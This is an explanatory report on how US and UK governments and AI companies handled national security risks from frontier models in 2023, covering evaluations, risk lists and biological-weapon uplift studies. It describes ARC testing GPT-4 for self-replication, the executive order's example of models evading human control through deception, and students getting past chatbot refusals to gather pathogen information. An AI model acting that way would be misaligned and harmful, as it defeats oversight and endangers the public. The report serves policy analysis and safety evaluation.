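# Managing national security risks from frontier AI models: government and industry roles in 2023

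## How frontier AI became a national security question in 2023

In October 2023, the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* used the term for general-purpose AI models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the time. In practice, this mainly meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The definition is relative, so a model can stop qualifying when a better one is built.

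In 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom began to treat frontier AI models as a possible national security problem. They worried that civilian products might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or might one day escape their operators' control. Military AI was a separate subject, and the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew on intelligence assessments, deliberately excluded it. Because private companies had built the models, the two governments had to work out with a handful of firms who should test, guard and report on them.

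### Foundation models, weights and compute

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The term describes how a model is made and used, while "frontier" describes how it compares with its rivals. The UK Government Office for Science, in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), described frontier AI as consisting mainly of foundation models in the form of very large neural networks. Many smaller or older foundation models were far from the frontier.

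Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, software runs through millions or billions of text documents and has the model predict each next word. The predictions are random at first, and the software improves them by repeatedly adjusting numbers inside the model called weights. A frontier model of 2023 had hundreds of billions of weights. The second phase, fine-tuning, is much cheaper and trains the model on curated examples to steer it towards particular tasks or behaviour the developer wants, such as refusing harmful requests.

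A frontier model's weights are very expensive to produce, but anyone who obtains a copy can run the model privately and fine-tune it further. The UK government discussion paper describes removing a model's safety features this way as relatively cheap. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let users send requests through an interface, which it can monitor and shut off. If it publishes the weights instead, as with the models now known as open-weight, it cannot take them back. Someone who steals unpublished weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads published ones.

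Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually written as a power of ten, so 10²⁶ operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. According to the British officials' figures, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over a decade. They put the cost of developing one of the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds in 2023 and expected it to reach hundreds of millions soon.

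Compute interested governments because it is countable and because it predicts something. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's researchers describe fitting a curve of the form

$L(C) = aC^b + c$

to much smaller training runs, some with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here *C* is the compute, *L* is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word), *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, and *c* is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to forecast its final loss, and the forecast was accurate.

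A model's loss at predicting words is a poor measure of its skill at a task such as altering a virus. OpenAI could also forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, but conceded that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. The British officials went further, saying that nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a larger model would have. A compute figure gives officials reason to expect a stronger model overall, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether it is dangerous.

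### Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which testers act as attackers or careless users and look for harmful outputs, flaws and ways to misuse the model. They may not know beforehand what they will find.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a specified harm and measures whether a model could do it or help with it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea in May 2023 and listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). The paper was concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguished capability from propensity, meaning whether a model tends to apply its abilities harmfully, and counted resistance to malicious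 users under propensity. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so therefore still has the capability, and the refusal is a safeguard that can fail.

Before GPT-4's release, red-teamers tested whether it could help people research unconventional weapons. They put questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes shortened the research by several hours. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC's staff connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server. They found it ineffective, but they had only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune it. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing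 the final version, with fine-tuning by ARC.

The term "red teaming" was used loosely throughout 2023. OpenAI classified ARC's work as red teaming, although it was a textbook dangerous-capability evaluation. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) likewise used "red-team testing" to cover results on biological weapons and self-replication. A company that reported red-teaming its model might have measured a particular danger, or might have had skilled people try to break the model for a few weeks.

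### The year in order

Nearly everything that governments and companies agreed in 2023 lacked the force of law.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Force |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | None |
| 4 May | Four chief executives meet Vice President Harris and senior officials at the White House | None |
| 21 July | Seven companies make commitments to the White House | Voluntary |
| 7 September | The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce issues its first progress report | None |
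| Late October | The UK government publishes three risk papers and *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to company practices | Advisory |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding on US agencies, with compulsory reporting for some companies |
| 30 October | The G7 governments issue a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park; the UK launches its AI Safety Institute | Political |
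| 27 November | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies publish guidelines for secure AI development | Advisory |
| December | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act | Binding law to follow |

GPT-4 was a large step up from GPT-3.5. It scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI published a long account of its safety tests but withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

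About seven weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google attended a meeting at the White House. According to the White House (2023), the President's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, attended along with the advisers on domestic policy and the economy, and national security was one of several risks listed, alongside jobs, privacy and civil rights. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) likewise warned of threats to safety and security as well as damage to civil rights and to trust in democracy.

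The July commitments, which covered testing, security and disclosure, gave prominence to biological and cyber risks. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien saw the national security implications of frontier models becoming more prominent, whereas earlier documents had set them beside privacy and fairness. Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the pledges as a bridge to government action.

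In Britain, security officials helped guide the government's work on frontier AI. The government had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's work on systems that could threaten public safety and global security. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The government published the risk papers on 26 October, and its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, highlighted their use of intelligence assessments. On the same day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The technology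 secretary told a parliamentary committee that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

Four days after Sunak's announcement, Biden made some reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, then signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley. A narrower statement there gave governments a role in testing models before release.

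Between March and November, the change was mostly in expectations. In tests, GPT-4 saved a would-be weapon-maker some research time, but it was often vague or wrong, and it performed poorly at building working cyber exploits. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that where the July commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released. British officials acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated. The 2023 evidence was thin, and governments were preparing for the next few models based on a trend and some early warning signs. Whether that preparation was premature depends on how fast one expected the models to improve.

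### The people and offices involved

The seven companies involved in July were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most often because they built leading models and agreed early to give the British Taskforce access to those models.

In the United States, much of the work fell to the Department of Commerce, a civilian ministry for trade and industry, and to its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The British equivalent was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce.

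The security agencies had older, narrower jobs. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence for the United States and protects its most sensitive government systems. Ee and O'Brien report that its head, Paul Nakasone, was among the officials who warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation. GCHQ is roughly Britain's equivalent of the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles cyber defence. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC says its assessment staff combine classified intelligence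 with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

### Why governments depended on the companies

The UK government security assessment counted 20 notable AI systems built in 2014, 13 by university teams and two by industry alone. Of the 21 it counted for 2022, industry built 20 alone and one with academia. Researchers, money, data and computing power had also moved to industry. Officials could study open-weight models without asking permission, but the assessment judged these models highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, so officials still needed companies' permission to study the systems of most concern.

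The government also had few people who knew what to look for. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce, the science ministry had roughly 1,500 staff but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his doctorate to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience, which was a real achievement, though the team was still small.

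The British assessment concluded that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into private-sector progress. On its scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. The missing facts could be as basic as the amount of compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI did not disclose.

Even the methods for judging the models came largely from the firms. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper argued that nothing could replace a developer's own evaluations, since its staff know the model's design and have deeper access than any outsider using an interface. ARC's trouble with GPT-4 had given this argument some support. But developers also had products to release, and the British discussion paper describes the incentive problem in the terms economists use for pollution. A company that releases a harmful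 model bears only part of the harm, and competitors put pressure on it to move quickly. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak said that companies should not "mark their own homework".

AI companies also depended a little on governments. Governments held intelligence about hostile states and knowledge of weapons that no company could acquire simply by hiring, and US officials had already begun briefing the laboratories on cyber threats. Because each side needed something from the other, much of 2023 looks like negotiation.

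Governments had to decide which risks belonged under national security, what companies must do about those risks, and whether civilian ministries or security agencies should check that companies had done it. On the first question, *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, notes how broad a range of risks the British included, from deepfakes to threats to human existence.

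## Which AI risks counted as national security risks

Between July and November 2023, the American and British governments produced or negotiated four lists of AI risks. Only the misuse of biology and attacks on computer systems appear on all four. The other risks on each list depended on its purpose.

The narrowest list of risks is part of a legal definition. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear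 (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" introduce these examples, so other dangers could also qualify. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

In July, the seven companies promised the White House that their red-teaming would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The September wording, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), was looser and called for attention to these subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company whose model only generated images could reasonably skip testing for biological risks.

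The list agreed at Bletchley had to suit all the signatories, including China. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, with special concern for cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It does not contain the phrase "national security". The fourth list, Annex B, is the British government's assessment of generative AI up to 2025.

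| Risk | Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | July commitments, red-teaming list | Bletchley Declaration, passage on frontier AI | Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes |
| Chemical and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as evasion of oversight | Yes, as self-replication | Yes | No separate entry |
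| Disinformation | No | No | Yes, as a risk AI may amplify | Yes |
| Fraud | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The table shows whether officials grouped a risk with weapons and hacking or dealt with it elsewhere, so a "no" does not mean that a government ignored the risk. For example, the executive order has separate passages on fraud and discrimination, and the declaration mentions bias and privacy before it turns to frontier AI.

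### Annex B and its forecasts

Annex B combines intelligence assessments with research, expert views and open sources. It does not indicate which judgements rest on which material, so an outside reader cannot tell how much secret evidence supports a particular judgement. Annex B leaves out military uses. The United States similarly dealt with its government's own use of AI for national security in a separate document, the White House memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Executive Order 14110 had called for.

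Annex B uses what the British government calls a probability yardstick to attach percentages to ordinary words, so readers can work out what many of its forecasts meant.

| Term | Probability | Example from Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI will keep making attacks easier for less skilled people |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt it as quickly as the general population |
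| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks will rise as AI enters more physical systems |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | By 2025 it will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | It will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

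Readers who skip the percentages can misread the terms. "Unlikely" here meant a roughly one-in-three chance that AI would fully automate hacking within about two years, which is less reassuring than the word sounds. The yardstick also measures only probability, so a highly unlikely event could still deserve more preparation than a likely one if it would kill thousands of people.

The UK government judged digital risks to be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. These included cyber-attacks, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. It expected political risks, such as deception of voters, to grow to equal them over the same period. It said physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. It also noted that attackers could tamper with an AI system by corrupting its training data or hijacking its output.

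Weapon instruction comes last in Annex B's list of the most significant risks. The officials thought AI could assemble knowledge useful for an attack but were almost certain the need for physical supplies would still impede sophisticated ones. The July commitments put biological, chemical and radiological risks first. The order differs partly because the officials were looking about 18 months ahead, while the companies' promises concerned future models.

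Annex B does not list loss of control, though it warns that unpredictable AI systems will almost certainly create unexpected risks. Overall, the officials expected generative AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones. They also listed excessive public anxiety as a danger, because it might stop people from adopting useful technology.

### Misuse, loss of control and rival states

The lists run together two separate matters: how a harm comes about and how much of the country it threatens.

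Misuse occurs when someone uses a model for a harmful purpose. Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. A model might act against the intentions of the people running it, or, as the UK government discussion paper points out, people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could not easily take them back. A rival state could also shift the balance of power by acquiring a leading model, even if the model worked as its designers intended.

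None of the four lists includes the risk of a rival state obtaining powerful AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the summit's concern about misuse to non-state actors. Annex B discusses criminals, terrorists, political activists and lone attackers. American officials were worried about China stealing models, and the companies separately promised to protect unreleased weights. But it would have been awkward to ask China to sign a warning about a rival obtaining powerful AI, and omitting it made broad agreement at Bletchley easier.

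Governments usually reserve "national security" for threats to the country as a whole that are serious enough to involve intelligence agencies, the armed forces or emergency powers. Police, regulators and hospitals deal with most threats to public safety. Societal harms, such as unequal treatment or lost trust, build up across many people's lives, often without any single emergency. Misuse can fall into any of these categories. For example, a criminal who steals one person's password is a matter for the police, but one who cuts off a region's electricity threatens national security.

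Annex B largely removes these differences by defining safety and security together as "the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population". Very few serious harms fall outside that definition. Its breadth suits an assessment meant to alert ministers to whatever might go wrong, but does little to help them decide which problems the security agencies should handle.

### Fraud and biased decisions

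Annex B includes fraud among the digital risks at the top of its ranking. An example is a gang cloning the voices of thousands of people and phoning their relatives to ask for money. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, similarly classed fraud as a threat to digital security. It drew on interviews and focus groups with about 50 people. The US executive order listed fraud as a "societal harm", separately from risks to national security, and left it mainly to consumer protection law.

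The American treatment fits most frauds better, because the victims need banks, telephone companies and police to act quickly, and spies can add little. The exception would be a fraud large enough to make people stop trusting the banking system, and section 3(k) refers to "national economic security". The order does not specify how large a fraud would have to be.

A later American executive order covered both fraud and the security of frontier models. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), included measures on the security of advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order also directed the Department of Justice to prioritise cybercrime that uses AI, under laws including those on identity fraud and wire fraud.

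Biased decisions are harder to class as a national security risk, because there may be no attacker. For example, a public agency might use a model to decide who receives a benefit, and the model might wrongly reject more applicants from one ethnic group. Deleting ethnicity from the data may not help, since a model can infer it from names, addresses and other details. The discussion paper classes bias as a societal harm but also calls it a kind of alignment problem, meaning that the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. A model that escapes its operators would also be an alignment problem in this sense.

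The official lists also disagree about bias and discrimination. The companies' red-teaming list includes bias alongside weapons, and Annex B mentions discriminatory systems under insecure use of AI in critical services. The executive order treats discrimination mainly as a civil rights issue. Janjeva and colleagues went further on accidents in general than any of the governments' lists. They argued that security officials should stop concentrating only on adversaries and also consider "improper AI adoption", including careless use in public services.

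The argument for counting AI failures as national security risks works for a failure that shuts down a hospital network. It is much weaker for a benefits system that treats people unfairly, where the useful remedies are published error rates, a right of appeal and enforcement of discrimination law. Treating that unfairness as a security matter would add secrecy, making it harder for people to see the problem and fix it. The harm to applicants can still be severe, and it is more immediate for them than the threat of a hypothetical weapon.

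### Election deepfakes and disinformation

Over about five months, documents differed on whether disinformation was a security risk. In July, the companies left it out of their red-teaming list and promised to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. They listed that promise under "trust", separately from "security". In late October, Annex B included disinformation among the main security risks. A few days later, the executive order grouped it with societal harms such as bias, although the order's provisions on labelling AI content fell under the principle that AI must be safe and secure.

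The Bletchley declaration placed disinformation just behind cybersecurity and biotechnology, but the summit's organisers assigned election disruption to a session on AI's integration into society rather than the one on misuse. The chairs' notes from the society session, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describe AI's societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy". Participants used milder language about cyber-attacks and weapons, judging that current models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people.

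Intent explains some of this movement. The British discussion paper classes deliberate disinformation as misuse and the accidental spread of false content as a societal harm. A chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date may mislead as many people as a foreign intelligence service that fakes a candidate's voice the night before a vote, but only the intelligence service is attacking the election. Officials who find a fake recording online often do not know at first who made it, so they may have to respond before they can classify it.

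Section 3(k) probably also left out disinformation because including it would have made it hard to set a threshold separating a few dangerous models from the rest. Few models could help a novice make a biological weapon, so testers can look for the ones that might, but almost any competent language model can write a false news story.

Disinformation was the risk that interviewees in the Turing Institute study raised most often, and there were already examples of it in 2023. Videos with AI-generated voices of politicians circulated before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, spread during his party's conference in October. In an experiment with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, people judging whether a machine had written a news article were correct about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

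Some interviewees pointed out that there was little solid evidence of malicious actors using generative AI to sway people. Propagandists also tend to repeat a small number of stories, so being able to generate hundreds of new ones may not help them much, and the discussion paper notes that human-written disinformation was already cheap. The better argument for concern was that AI could be used to tailor messages to individuals and to release convincing fakes too late for fact-checkers to respond. A last-minute fake could matter in a close election even if most propaganda has little effect.

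Annex B forecast that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026 and might erode trust in government. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* reports that the experts behind the 2026 edition of an international scientific review found growing concern about deepfakes, alongside biological weapons and cyber-attacks. This supports the direction of the forecast but does not establish how much online content is synthetic or whether it has reduced trust. The forecast is also too vague to score, because "could" is not a term on the yardstick and the officials never specified how much content would count as a large proportion.

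### The dispute over the label

Treating an AI risk as a national security matter lets officials with security clearances work on it, and they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons. Professional Security's *AI safety report*, an article on an expert review of AI risks, reports the reviewers' view that biological and chemical risks are hard to assess because much of the relevant research is classified. Treating a risk this way can also let the government use legal powers, such as those Biden used under the Defense Production Act. It also creates urgency, which helps when the danger may arrive before a legislature finishes debating it.

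These benefits are greatest for weapons and serious cyber-attacks, and slight for biased decisions. But fewer people can check what officials do in secret. Janjeva and colleagues supported government testing of models but wanted the process open enough for the public to trust its conclusions.

Civil-society groups objected to the Bletchley summit's priorities as well as its secrecy. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners, including trade unions, Amnesty International and Mozilla, wrote to Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), written for the campaign group Connected by Data, reports that they called the summit a "closed door event" that gave too much attention to speculative existential risks. They wanted ministers to deal with people losing jobs because of an algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric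 surveillance and discredited predictive policing, and argued that solving these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The letter criticized the summit's focus on frontier systems and the influence of the companies that built them, but not the phrase "national security". The objection still applies to the security framing, because the summit's two main subjects, misuse and loss of control, were close to the three examples in the executive order.

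Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made a related complaint in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. The companies' definition did leave them out, because it covered only models more capable than the best ones available. The British definition also included models that matched the best, but it still left out the older and simpler systems that landlords, employers and police forces might be using.

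The British government replied that the summit's focus was "not to minimise" wider societal risks. It pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and added sessions on elections, bias, crime and online safety. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports the officials' argument that existing forums mainly covered other parts of AI governance, so frontier safety needed a specific discussion. In its statement as chair, the UK government recorded substantive discussion of societal effects but said participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

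This was a fair defence of holding one specialised meeting, but it did less to answer the complaint about who had been invited. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events that autumn, let a wider range of people speak, but not to the ministers and chief executives at Bletchley.

The claim that security crowded out present harms is harder to prove. Executive Order 14110 covered weapons, workers' rights, discrimination and consumer protection, so a government could address all of them at once. The critics had a stronger case in Britain, where frontier risks were the focus of the Prime Minister's summit and a new institute. Even so, the letter shows an imbalance of attention and access. To prove crowding out, its signatories would have needed evidence that the frontier programme had caused regulators to lose money or staff, or to drop work on existing harms.

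Britain and the United States still treated AI risks as security risks after the politicians who introduced that label left office. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its sections on civil rights and workers. The next month, a new British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Trump's own order of June 2026 again treated the most advanced models as potential dual-use tools and provided for voluntary national security oversight of them.

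## Help with biological and chemical weapons

The official risk lists of 2023 included biological and chemical weapons because of the worry that a chatbot would help someone build a weapon they could not have built otherwise. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", and much of the dispute about AI and weapons is about how much uplift models provide.

### Defining uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For a goal that either succeeds or fails, it is the difference between two probabilities:

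$U = P(\text{success with the model and other tools}) - P(\text{success with the other tools alone})$

Both probabilities are for the same person attempting the same thing. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which can give a very different impression. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million doubles it, and so does a model that raises it from 10 per cent to 20 per cent.

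The result also depends heavily on what the "other tools" are. Even an encyclopaedia gives a lot of uplift compared with nothing. Most studies use ordinary internet access as the baseline, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends as the most easily accessible alternative. The baseline should also include textbooks and scientific papers, since a determined person could read them. An expert's help is a much harder standard to beat. A model that only matches a good tutor might help an amateur a great deal but adds little to a state weapons programme that already employs specialists.

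Saved time is hard to classify. Under the formula above, the hours of research that GPT-4 saved its red-teamers would count only if an attacker would otherwise have given up or run out of time. Anthropic described uplift, when it announced its Fable 5 model in June 2026, as help with causing serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, and a few saved hours would hardly fit that description.

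Testers also have to choose which version of a model to study. Testing the public version, which refuses some requests, shows what an ordinary user can get, while testing a version without safeguards shows what someone might get by defeating them. Tests without safeguards will usually measure more help.

### The argument and the objections to it

The concern rests on the claim that models contain knowledge useful for making weapons. They can learn a good deal of biology from the scientific papers in their training text. The main objection in 2023 was that the models were unreliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so small error rates add up. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time. This objection weakens as models improve.

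The argument also depends on models passing their knowledge to people who lack it. Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that a model can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and raise points the person did not know to ask about. An ordinary search engine cannot do this. But he left open whether the models of the time taught such subjects better than a search engine did. Novices also struggle to tell a good answer from a confidently stated mistake, and people who can tell the difference need less help.

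Such help matters only if lack of knowledge is what stops people from making these weapons. There is some historical support for this. Sandbrink cites a hypothesis about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its chief scientist had a doctorate in virology but apparently failed to understand the difference between a bacterium and the poison it produces.

Biological attacks were still very rare in 2023, even though a lot of dangerous information was already online. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database that records 36 of them among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The median death toll of the biological attacks was zero. Something besides missing information must have held people back. It could have been a lack of skill, laboratory access or interest, or fear of discovery,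 but the historical record does not show which of these mattered.

Finally, the other barriers must be falling, or attackers must be able to get past them. Anthropic's 2025 article cites cheaper synthetic genetic material, standardised kits and easy access to basic laboratory equipment. Someone without laboratory skills might also pay others to do the work. The usual objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Suppliers can also raise barriers by checking who orders genetic material and what they order, although some did not in 2023. Annex B also identified physical supplies as the obstacle likely to last.

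An attacker has to get past every barrier, so help with planning increases the danger only to the extent that the attacker can get past the others.

### The first warnings

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four participants without scientific training used GPT-4 and several other chatbots. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, outlined how scientists could make them and suggested where to find materials and skilled help. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third encountered no refusals.

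The exercise was good evidence that safeguards were weak at the time. It did not reliably measure uplift, because no group attempted the same task with only a search engine. Soice and colleagues described it as a qualitative exercise without detailed records. The students had some idea of what to ask because they had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. They also did no laboratory work.

Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet enable a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. But they predicted that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". An hour of questions to a chatbot is too little evidence for that prediction.

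Their most interesting proposal was to leave the relevant papers out of the models' training data. They estimated that excluding less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, could eliminate nearly all of the risk. Models would then be less useful to researchers in the affected fields, mainly virology.

Anthropic tested more extensively, spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a private interface without the usual monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied. Larger models did better. The company thought that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse and let people do things they could not do with the internet alone. It judged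 both effects "likely small today" but growing fairly quickly.

Anthropic withheld the details because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check its judgement. It also listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it wanted to run repeatedly in future. Its claim about uplift therefore rested largely on the impressions of experts, who could recognise a useful answer where a novice might not.

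### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented these findings to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps towards a biological weapon required specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. Current models could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without suitable safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

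Amodei was extrapolating from the general pace of AI progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or somewhere between 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years.

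Even if those figures were right, they would not show when a model could fill a particular gap in someone's knowledge of biology. Amodei also had to rely on his testers' early observations and assume that the weak areas would improve along with everything else. This was a reasonable guess, but he called it "a straightforward extrapolation", which makes it sound more certain than it was. His company also had an interest in appearing responsible, but he asked Congress to make safety testing compulsory and accepted that this might slow the industry considerably.

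The forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. It is hard to score because it was about models without safeguards, and developers did add safeguards. The absence of a catastrophic attack would not prove Amodei wrong, because he was predicting what such models could help people do.

### The first controlled studies

RAND, an American policy research institute, published an interim report in October 2023. Its summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, says that models could produce worrying text but leaves the practical effect to future research. For the final report in January 2024, Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without access to a model.

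Twelve teams of three people played groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

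Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, *B*, and operational feasibility, *O*. The researchers combined these into a viability score:

$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

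Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The *p*-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

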